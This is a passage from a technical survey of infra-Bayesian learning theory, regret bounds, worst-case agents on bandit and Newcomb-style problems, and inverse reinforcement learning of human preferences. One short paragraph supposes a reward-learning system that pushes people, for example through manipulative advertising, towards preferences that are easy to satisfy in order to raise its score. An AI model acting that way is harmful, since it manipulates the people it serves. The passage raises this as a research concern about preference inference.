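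The agent can do better if its class contains more hypotheses, because several can be true at once. "Anything can happen" is true and guarantees a reward of 0, while "every even bit is 0" is also true and guarantees 500. If the class also contains the true hypothesis "every even bit is 0 and the odd bits alternate", which guarantees 1,000, then an agent with low regret relative to every hypothesis in the class must come close to 1,000. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state the general result that the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

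Researchers who study adversarial environments usually compare the agent with the single action that would have been best in hindsight. Earlier work showed that in some environments with several states, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. To avoid this, Appel and Kosoy aim for the guaranteed value instead.

### Kosoy's imprecise bandits

The definition of regret is useful only if some algorithm can keep regret low. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives such an algorithm for slot-machine problems in which each arm has a credal set over outcomes instead of fixed odds.

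One of the thesis's examples is a city with two sets of traffic lights. One road leads to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each day the agent chooses how long each light stays green or red, with the goal of minimizing drivers' waiting time. The average number of trips on the crossing road and the average total number of leisure trips are fixed but unknown. How residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema can depend on the weather, which films are showing, or the lights.

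Standard bandit theory does not cover this case because the odds are not fixed and the reward need not vary smoothly with the agent's choice. Drivers may suddenly change their habits when a light's duration passes some threshold. The agent can still guarantee some level of performance by using the same timings at both crossings. The expected waiting time then depends only on the two fixed averages, however the residents divide themselves, so the agent has to learn only those two numbers.

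Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, repeats this cycle:

1. Among the hypotheses it has not yet discarded, it finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward and adopts that hypothesis's best arm.
2. It plays this arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes.
3. It stops once the average is precise enough to narrow down the remaining hypotheses substantially.
4. It discards every hypothesis that is too far from fitting the average, and starts again.

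Among the hypotheses it has not discarded, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest worst-case reward and pulls the arm that guarantees that reward. If the arm earns at least the guaranteed reward, the agent has no regret, even if the hypothesis is false. If the arm keeps earning less, the average outcome contradicts the hypothesis, and the agent can discard it.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after N rounds is at most proportional to

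$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^{2}\,C.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_Z | How many numbers describe a hypothesis |
| D_W | How many linear conditions a hypothesis places on the average outcome |
| C | The difference between the highest and lowest possible reward |
| R | How unevenly the conditions can respond to different arms and hypotheses, much like a condition number in linear algebra |
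| S | The sine of the smallest angle at which the conditions meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes |

S matters because the agent knows the conditions only approximately. If the conditions meet the edge at a shallow angle, an average outcome can almost satisfy them and still be far from every outcome they allow. A small error in the estimate then causes a large error in the predicted reward.

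When there are finitely many outcomes, the thesis gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. With four outcomes, rewards between −1 and 1, one condition, hypotheses described by two numbers, an R of 2 and an S of 1, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.2, a tenth of the reward range, after about 25 billion rounds. If each hypothesis takes ten numbers to describe, the number of rounds rises to about 14.5 trillion. As with the delegating agent, the algorithm may learn much faster than the proof guarantees. If there is a clear gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, regret grows only logarithmically with N.

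Kosoy also proves that D_Z, R and S cannot be dropped from the bound. The algorithm needs hypotheses that set averages equal to something, such as "leisure trips average 0.6", where 1 is the maximum. A designer who only partly understands the world would often want to say instead that an average is at least a certain amount. The construction for S shows that in one family of these "at least" hypotheses, regret has to grow roughly as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. The exponent is 0.8 with 11 dimensions and 0.98 with 101, which is barely better than not learning at all.

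### A general theory of what can be learned

Appel and Kosoy (2025) study which classes of credal-set hypotheses an agent can learn. They extend the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. An agent with some belief about the world should choose actions that either earn nearly the best reward or reveal that the belief is wrong. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent may have to give up even when it does this as well as possible.

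With credal sets, a belief agrees with a hypothesis if it lies inside the hypothesis's set. Suppose the agent believes that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and a hypothesis says that the chance is between 40% and 60%. There is no disagreement, although the hypothesis allows much that the belief rules out. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure distance in one direction only:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu).$$

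It is zero when Ψ lies entirely inside Φ. For D they use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Write V_M for the value that hypothesis M guarantees, B for the agent's current belief, f_B(a) for the lower expectation of reward that B gives action a, and p for the probabilities with which the agent picks its action. One form of the coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{M}\Big(V_M-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f_B(a)]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(B(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big).$$

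The first two terms give the reward lost if M is true. The last term subtracts the information gained, weighted by γ. A second form, dec_ε, uses the best γ for a given precision ε.

In each round, the algorithm forms a belief and chooses its action by minimizing this coefficient. Its regret over T rounds is at most 2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T) and δ is a small probability that the estimates fail. Here β bounds the total squared distance between the beliefs and any true hypothesis, and α bounds how much the beliefs overestimate reward.

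The agent forms its beliefs by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some share of the money, and the agent sets the market's odds so that the total stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep falling outside its credal set, its bettor makes a steady profit. But no bettor can own more than the total, so the odds cannot stay outside the set for long. With a δ of 0.001, β is at most 14.5 for 1,000 hypotheses and 21.4 for a million. These bounds are close to what Bayesian updating achieves for ordinary hypotheses.

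An extra bettor keeps the market's beliefs from being too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to gain by correcting it. The extra bettor always bets on lower rewards, so it profits if the market is too optimistic. Over a million rounds with the same δ, the last two terms of the bound add up to about 7,400, or 0.0074 per round. The rest of the bound depends on how hard the class is to learn.

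If dec_ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the beliefs are accurate enough, regret grows as a power of T below 1. If dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The proven upper and lower limits on regret do not match. For instance, if dec_ε shrinks as the square root of ε, the upper limit grows as T^(3/4) and the lower limit as T^(1/2).

For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound is proportional to D_Z instead of its square. The theory also covers environments with several states, provided that they reset after each episode. With H steps per episode, |𝒮| states and |𝒜| actions, regret after T episodes is at most about H√(|𝒮|³|𝒜|T). An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows as T^(2/3). For ten steps, ten states and four actions, with rewards on the same scale and ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds guarantee an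 average regret of 0.1 after about 40 million episodes. Guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 4 billion episodes under the new bound and about 40 billion under the older one. Appel and Kosoy do not have an efficient way to run their algorithm, and it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm could match its √T rate.

### Is the worst case the right case?

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. In an online discussion of the theory, one reader remarked that their worst case was a fatal stroke within seconds, but that they did not choose policies by how well they did in that event. The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over hypotheses. A stroke in the next few seconds can be very unlikely under one of these hypotheses, and the agent can learn this and plan accordingly.

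People sometimes judge bets by their worst-case expected value too. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Kosoy discusses, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet that pays $100 if they name the colour drawn less for the second urn than for the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because under any one probability the bets on red and black from the second urn are worth $100 in total, so they can't both be worth less than $50. If the chance of red could be anything from 40% to 60%, each of these bets has a worst-case expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

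A regret bound requires little of the agent when the environment is more favourable than its hypotheses guarantee, and this is harder to defend. Suppose a hypothesis guarantees that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7 per round, and the arm actually yields 0.8. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent can earn 100 units more than the guarantee, but it could deliberately forgo all of them and still have zero regret. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the arm yields at least 0.8, low regret rules this out. The agent's good behaviour therefore depends on the designer having included a true hypothesis that guarantees a high enough reward.

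### A true hypothesis still has to be in the class

The same dependence means that infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability but does not remove it. Some credal set in the class must still contain the true distribution. The set of all distributions always does, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure in complete ignorance. Each fact a designer adds raises the guarantee but also the risk that the hypothesis is false. In the traffic example, if longer red lights keep people at home, the total number of leisure trips is no longer constant and the bound does not apply.

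A designer can leave a margin for error. If the rule is that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 99%, the guarantee in the betting game falls only from 500 to 490. But "at least" rules like this one can be very slow to learn in many dimensions.

Kosoy answers that a hypothesis class can contain a useful simplification of the truth even if it does not contain the truth. One could start from a prior over all computable worlds, which is far too large to use, and replace each world with a simpler credal set that includes it. This seems plausible for a robot, whose own movements follow steady probabilities even though the people around it do not. Nobody has shown how to choose such simplifications for the world at large, or that the resulting guarantees would be strong enough to matter.

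There is also some dispute about whether exact hypotheses are out of reach. A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* pointed out that a learner can recognize a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell which function it is by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other, where the first answer is the number of points and the second is 1. The reply was that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely anyone could specify a class that is practical to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

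### Environments that predict the agent

Other agents are one of the main reasons a learner cannot model its world exactly, and infra-Bayesian theory has a result about them that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the agent considers two environments, one where the predictor expects it to take one box and one where the predictor expects it to take both. A simple maximin agent takes both boxes, because that guarantees at least $1,000, while taking only the closed box could yield nothing.

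Diffractor and Vanessa add a rule they call the Nirvana trick, under which an agent that acts against the prediction receives an infinite reward. The worst case is now always one in which the prediction is correct. Taking one box therefore guarantees a million dollars and taking both still guarantees only $1,000, so the agent takes one.

One critic called this a shell game, because the infinite reward only excludes the cases the designer already wanted to exclude. Kosoy answered that a newer version of the mathematics gets the same result without the infinite reward, and that the critic had missed the more important point about learning. In repeated games of this type, an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it whenever the game satisfies a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, the agent's reward must not depend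 on what it would do after observations that have no chance of occurring. Kosoy is inclined to think that no learner should have to meet a stricter standard, because an agent that sees something its hypothesis ruled out should drop the hypothesis.

### What the theory had delivered by 2023

The most detailed criticism came in February 2023 from a mathematician who had spent about three months studying the theory under Kosoy's mentorship. The reviewer thought infra-Bayesianism probably did improve on the classical treatment of unrealizable environments, but could not tell by how much. In the reviewer's view, the work was mostly definitions and conjectures, and very little could be proved about infra-Bayesian agents that could not also be proved about AIXI, the idealized Bayesian agent that Kosoy's programme starts from. The reviewer advised newcomers to try the underlying problems on their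 own first.

Kosoy replied that Tian and colleagues' algorithm and a forthcoming paper on bandits showed that reasonable regret bounds were possible. The 2024 and 2025 papers confirm this. In the traffic light example, an agent has a proven bound where the classical methods have none. But the papers only cover problems without lasting consequences, while the reviewer's complaint was about agents in the wider world.

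The reviewer also doubted that powerful AI systems would resemble any idealized agent closely enough for such theorems to matter. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Kosoy usually answers such doubts by saying that working out the mathematics brings more understanding than philosophical argument does. The 2025 paper does not settle the matter, since it concerns algorithms that people design from the start, not whatever a trained network computes.

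Traps are a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism was never meant to solve. Kosoy's bandits have no lasting state, and Appel and Kosoy's environments reset after every episode. If a designer puts both environments of the two-button problem into a single credal set, the agent gets the best guarantee by secretly tossing a coin to choose a button. An agent that does this has zero regret but still enters the trap half the time.

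Computation is no easier than before. Kosoy leaves open when IUCB can run efficiently. The prediction market needs finite lists of hypotheses and outcomes, and at every round it has to find odds that balance the bets of every hypothesis. A general-purpose agent would need a vast number of hypotheses, as the 2023 reviewer pointed out, which would also make it learn very slowly. An infra-Bayesian agent run on a real computer has to begin with a short list of simple hypotheses.

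## The first infra-Bayesian agents in code

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this limited kind and describe it as the first proof-of-concept implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They test it on small problems in which every step offers the same choices and no action changes what the agent can do later.

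### Storing a belief as corners

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, so a program can't list them all. Suppose an agent knows only that one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The possible pairs of probabilities fill a rectangle. The expected reward of the next pull is linear in these probabilities, so its smallest value over the rectangle, the lower expectation, always occurs at a corner. The program can therefore compute it by checking only the four corners.

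The program stores every belief as a finite list of extreme points. Each point is an affine measure, with the weight and offset that infra-Bayesian updating needs. Because the update rule is linear, it maps extreme points to extreme points, so the list does not grow as observations arrive.

A designer can combine beliefs in two ways. If probabilities for the beliefs are available, the program takes a weighted average. If there is no basis for choosing probabilities, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, the program puts all the beliefs' points into one list and scores a policy by the worst one. For a policy that would earn 0.8 under one belief and 0.2 under another, an equally weighted average gives 0.5 and the combined list gives 0.2. The designer can also nest the two operations, for example by averaging over the odds within each of two scenarios and then taking the lower average.

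Averaging can take a lot of computation, because it may need a point for every way of picking one point from each belief. Averaging ten beliefs with two points each could produce 1,024 points, whereas the combined list would have 20.

To choose an action, the agent considers a finite set of policies, some of which randomize between actions. It computes each policy's worst value over the stored points, adopts the policy whose worst value is highest, and draws an action from it. Then it updates the stored points on the result. For slot machines with fixed odds, it needs only how often it has pulled each arm and how often that arm has paid, not the full history.

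If the list has a single point, the worst case is the only case, so the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving the infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents the same hypotheses and random seeds. Their regret curves coincided exactly. This is a useful test of the code, but it doesn't exercise the parts that make the agent infra-Bayesian.

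### Two arms with uncertain odds

The first experiment to do so uses the rectangle above. At every step, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new odds for both arms within their ranges, so past payouts don't reliably predict the next one.

The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4 per step, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 had given higher rewards for thousands of steps. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior by arguing that a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower arm 1's odds as soon as the agent switched.

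Each Bayesian rival starts out certain that the odds are at one corner of the rectangle. Three of the corners favour arm 2, which the infra-Bayesian agent also pulls. Only the rival certain that the odds are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1, and it never switches. If the odds are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per step, or 50 units over 100 steps. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest loss over the same period is 30 units, when the odds are 0.7 and 0.4.

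This only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the rectangle would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it would also choose arm 2. They are right that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian should use, but few designers would choose a prior that is certain of one corner. A more informative comparison would use a Bayesian that starts from the uniform prior and treats the odds as fixed. A run of poor payouts from arm 2 could then make it switch to arm 1, and a hostile mechanism could exploit that.

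The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret, because it maximizes guaranteed reward instead. An agent that picked arm 1 at random 37.5% of the time would have an expected regret of at most 18.75 units over 100 steps, whatever the odds, but its guaranteed reward would be 36.25 units, compared with 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

Regret here means the shortfall from the better arm under the actual odds, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it still grows linearly. Appel and Kosoy's theory instead measures regret against the value that the agent's hypothesis guarantees, and by that measure the agent has none. But it also has nothing to learn, because it holds only one hypothesis about the ranges, whereas Kosoy's bandit algorithm has to choose among many.

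### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues use, the open box contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes only the closed box, and let a be the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The simulated predictor reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The agent's expected reward is therefore

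$$10\big[p(2a-1)+(1-a)\big]+(1-p).$$

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by 20a − 11, which is positive when a is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. At 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which maximizes the expected payoff.

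The agent succeeds because it calculates how its whole policy affects the prediction. A causal decision theorist treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed and takes both, even when the predictor is nearly perfect. The worst-case rule has no effect here because the agent starts out knowing the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, which leaves only one scenario to consider. Any program that maximized the formula above would make the same choices. An evidential decision theorist, who treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, would also take one box when the predictor is accurate enough. Aryal and colleagues argue that such a reasoner gets the right answer for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, but this experiment doesn't include any of those problems.

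They also report optimal behaviour in some related games, including Death in Damascus, in which a traveller tries to avoid being in the city where a predictor expects to find them. Some of these games require the agent to randomize, which it can do because the policies it chooses from include randomized ones.

The project began with a more ambitious aim. Paul Rapoport supervised it through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and the entry in SPAR's *Research Projects* gives the goal as an agent that "converges to optimal policies on Newcomb-like problems". To converge, the agent would have to learn how the predictor behaves from repeated play. James Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that ordinary agents, which learn a value for each action, may never settle on the best policy in such problems. The agent in the experiment avoids this difficulty because it knows the predictor's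 rule from the start, so the experiment leaves open whether an infra-Bayesian agent could reach the same answer by learning.

### The trap bandit

The last experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. Aryal and colleagues call this arm a trap, although it doesn't lead to a state the agent cannot leave. The agent faces the same two arms after a reward of −1,000 as before.

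The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents it is compared with assign prior probabilities to both. A *greedy* Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. The regret figures use each pull's expected loss in the actual world, whether or not a catastrophe happened on that pull.

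| Actual worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 64.5% | 624 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |

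These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. With those settings, the trapped arm earns an average of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore means one pull of the trapped arm, and 624 means 65 pulls.

The Bayesian with the wrong prior finds the higher-reward arm and keeps pulling it until a catastrophe shows that the world is risky. An agent that pulled this arm from the start would have a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 100 pulls, close to the 64.5% in the table. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, which Kosoy's delegating agent adapts. With the wrong prior, it lowered median regret only to 581 and left the catastrophe rate unchanged.

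With the correct prior, the greedy Bayesian and the infra-Bayesian agent perform equally well, and a much less accurate prior would also be enough. If the chance of a risky world is r, the better-paying arm earns 0.7 − 10r on average, which is below 0.3 whenever r is above 4%. A greedy Bayesian that put the chance of a risky world at 10% or 50% would therefore start out avoiding that arm. The large gap in the table depends on a prior that is at least 96% confident of safety when almost all the worlds are dangerous. Designers do underestimate rare disasters, so such a mistake is possible, but it wouldn't affect the infra-Bayesian agent, which never uses the probability of a risky world.

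The fourth row shows the drawback of this immunity. In a safe world the arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent quickly learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. The worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so the agent can't learn from pulling it whether its world is risky. The agent ends up with about 30 units of reward when it could have had about 70.

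Whether that is a good trade depends on how common risky worlds are, which the infra-Bayesian agent does not estimate. When 1% of worlds are risky, a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior loses roughly 600 units in each of those and very little in the rest, so its average loss is well under 15 units per run, compared with nearly 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A designer might still accept the higher average loss if a catastrophe were much worse than the −1,000 used here. The Bayesian's catastrophe rate of 1.5% is higher than the expected share of risky worlds, presumably because of chance in a limited number of runs.

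The agent's caution also depends on which dangers the designer lists, and adding one can make a worst-case agent less safe in the worlds it actually meets. Suppose the list included a third kind of world, in which the trap is on the worse-paying arm. Either arm could then be trapped, and the worst-case average would be −9.3 for the better-paying arm and −9.7 for the other. An agent that knew which arm paid better, but had no evidence yet about the trap, would get its best guarantee, −4.5 per pull, by tossing a coin to choose an arm. In the original risky worlds, it would at first pull the trapped arm half the time.

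### From single choices to plans

In every experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent's set of possibilities includes the true world. The theory's main promise is good performance when a learner cannot describe its world exactly, which the betting game with predictable even bits would test more directly. Aryal and colleagues also do not compare their agent with a version that discards the offsets, so the experiments don't isolate what the offsets contribute.

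Offsets and traps in the strict sense matter most when an agent has to carry out a plan over several steps. A minimal test might involve a machine that earns 1 unit a day until it breaks, then nothing. Servicing it costs 0.1 units and leaves a 5% chance that it breaks overnight. Without servicing, the chance is between 2% and 20%. With two days left, skipping the service on both days has a worst-case expected total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 units, while servicing today and skipping tomorrow gives 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85. A worst-case planner therefore services the machine on the first day only.

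Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have had methods for this kind of planning since 2005. These methods work backwards from the last step and assume the least favourable probabilities at each step. Learning the probability ranges at the same time is harder, but Tian and colleagues' algorithm does something equivalent for environments that reset after each episode, and it is efficient enough to run. A natural next step would be to code an agent that combines such planning with infra-Bayesian updates. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step decisions under Knightian uncertainty as their main direction for future work and say that some of their planned extensions are underway. Their current program handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. They have not yet extended it to continuous states or to function approximation, which replaces the explicit list of points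 with a neural network or similar model.

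## Learning a person's reward from behaviour

Most of the agents described so far either receive a reward that somebody else defined or copy a mentor and need no reward. Neither approach is often suitable for a system meant to serve a particular person, because nobody can write down everything they want, and a system that copies a person is limited to what that person already knows how to do. The system then has to infer the person's reward function from their behaviour.

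*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. In an *assistance game*, the person and the system are both players, and the person's reward function scores them both. Only the person knows that function, so the system has a reason to watch, ask and defer while it is unsure. Both approaches need a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions.

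### One poker call, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot supply that assumption. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the last two tens. That is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

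Alice may have called because she wants the money and, judging by the odds, expects to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money. In that case, she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, so if Alice wants the money, an assistant that picked the wrong one would try to lose it. The general argument includes two more explanations, both stranger than these.

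| What Alice wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To win the money | Trusts the odds and takes the action that serves her goal |
| Bob to win the money | Trusts Bob's confidence and takes the action that serves her goal |
| Nothing | Calls, whatever her goal is |
| To call | Takes whichever action she wants to take |

If Alice also calls in hands where she has seen that Bob's cards are worse, she presumably wants the money, assuming she acts sensibly on what she sees. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. Even complete data on what a person would do in every possible situation would give a system only the policy, and every reward function has some planner that turns it into that policy. For example, a planner that maximizes a reward R and a planner that minimizes −R produce the same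 policy.

The assistant's regret can be large. Under any policy, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable values of R. That difference is the maximum possible regret, so at least one of the two regrets is half the maximum or more, as in the two-button problem.

Theorists usually get around results like this by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function, and argue that this does not help. A program that combines an empty reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless is hardly longer than a program for the behaviour alone. An explanation that people would accept has to contain much more. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much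 they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation has to separate the part of each price that came from this bias from the part that came from a taste for chocolate or wine.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation can be long and still be the shortest one available, if goals and planning really are what produces the behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, since "these events happen" is a degenerate law that fits every observation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. But the objection leaves the problem of opposite rewards untouched. Changing "maximize" to "minimize" and reversing the sign of the reward adds almost nothing to a program, so simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite. (Kosoy has a reply, which belongs to a proposed protocol for inferring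 a user's goals.)

The ambiguity is more dangerous when the system can influence the person it is learning from. If it assumes that people always act on their real preferences, it will treat a purchase after a manipulative advertisement as evidence that the buyer likes the product. It could then earn a high score by pushing people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. To recognize this as manipulation, the system needs an explanation in which the advertisement changed the buyer's planner but not their reward function.

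### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation. The most common one is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta R(b)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(a)-R(b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

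If a viewer picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% of the time, the natural log of the ratio is about 1. If β is 1, a thriller is then worth one unit more than a comedy. If β is 2, it is worth half a unit more, and if β is −1, one unit less. Assuming that β is positive rules out the opposite reward and recovers the ranking. Knowing β also determines the size of the differences. An unknown constant remains, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the choices.

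Sequences of actions leave the reward function more ambiguous. Adding one unit of reward for every step a walker takes towards a restaurant, and subtracting one for every step away, doesn't change the best route, so watching the walker cannot reveal whether their reward function includes these terms. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under three standard models of behaviour: optimal action, Boltzmann rationality, and a variant of Boltzmann rationality that favours keeping future choices random. They credit earlier work by Cao and colleagues with showing that watching the same person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

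A designer can also fix part of the reward function by hand, for example by declaring that one *anchor action* always has a known reward. Under such a convention, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the inferred reward. The bound multiplies errors in estimating the person's policy by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for someone who looks about 100 steps ahead, and by a constant that is larger when the anchor action is rarer in the data.

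If no behaviour model seems trustworthy, a system can learn one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this with supervised learning, so it can handle behaviour that is far from optimal in unfamiliar ways. Someone still has to supply training examples with known rewards, and those examples contain the normative assumption.

All the simple models are wrong about people to some extent. People discount the future hyperbolically, so they become impatient when a reward is close, and they are sensitive to risk in ways the standard models leave out. Skalse and Abate doubt that any behaviour model will ever be free of such errors, so they ask which errors an inference can tolerate. Random mistakes are fairly harmless because Boltzmann-rationality allows for them, but systematic ones are worse. If a diner picks the top item on an unchanging menu 80% of the time out of habit, a system with β set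 to 1 infers that this dish is worth 1.39 units more than the alternative, and observing more meals only increases its confidence.

### A person who is still learning

Many people also don't yet know what they like. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about someone's preferences while that person is still learning them. A learner acts for T steps and sees the reward of each action. A predictor sees the learner's situations and actions but not the rewards, and guesses the reward function after every step.

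Their weaker assumption is that the learner's total regret over T steps is at most some sublinear f(T). The predictor can then guess that the learner's latest action is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and only one situation, anyone who followed these guesses would have a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) is √T, that is 101 over 10,000 steps, or an average of about 1% of the maximum reward per step. With several situations, the predictor remembers the latest action in each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

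Under this assumption, no method can guarantee learning more than the person's best action. A subscriber who only watches thrillers has zero regret if thrillers are the only films they enjoy, and also if they enjoy all films equally. The service can't tell these cases apart however long it observes the subscriber, so in the worst case the total error in its reward estimates grows linearly over time. This error starts to matter when the service runs out of thrillers and has to recommend something else.

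The stronger assumption is that the learner is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and acts on reward estimates that become accurate over time, with a total error of at most f(T). The predictor counts how often each action occurs and converts the frequencies into rewards with the logarithm above. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the guess at step t is at most

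$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal A|T/\delta)}{t-1}}+\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and κ is the probability of the rarest one. (The bound begins once the learner has tried every action, and it fixes the unknown constant by requiring the rewards to have a given sum.)

For the viewer who picks comedies 27% of the time, with f(t) = √t and δ = 0.05, the error bound after 10,000 films is about 0.43. This is nearly as large as the rewards, which are 0.5 and −0.5 if they sum to zero. After a million films the bound falls to about 0.05. The bound is weaker for a more decisive viewer. If β is 5, comedies make up only 0.7% of the choices, and the bound after a million films is still about 0.51. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a predictor could match the learner's eventual choice probabilities without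 the factor 1/κ.

Both assumptions concern the learner's long-run behaviour. If someone settles into a suboptimal habit, their regret grows linearly and neither theorem applies.

### Why a small reward error can lead to large regret

So far the goal has been an accurate reward function. A system that acts on a learned reward function searches for the actions that score highest, and these can be actions that rarely occurred in the data.

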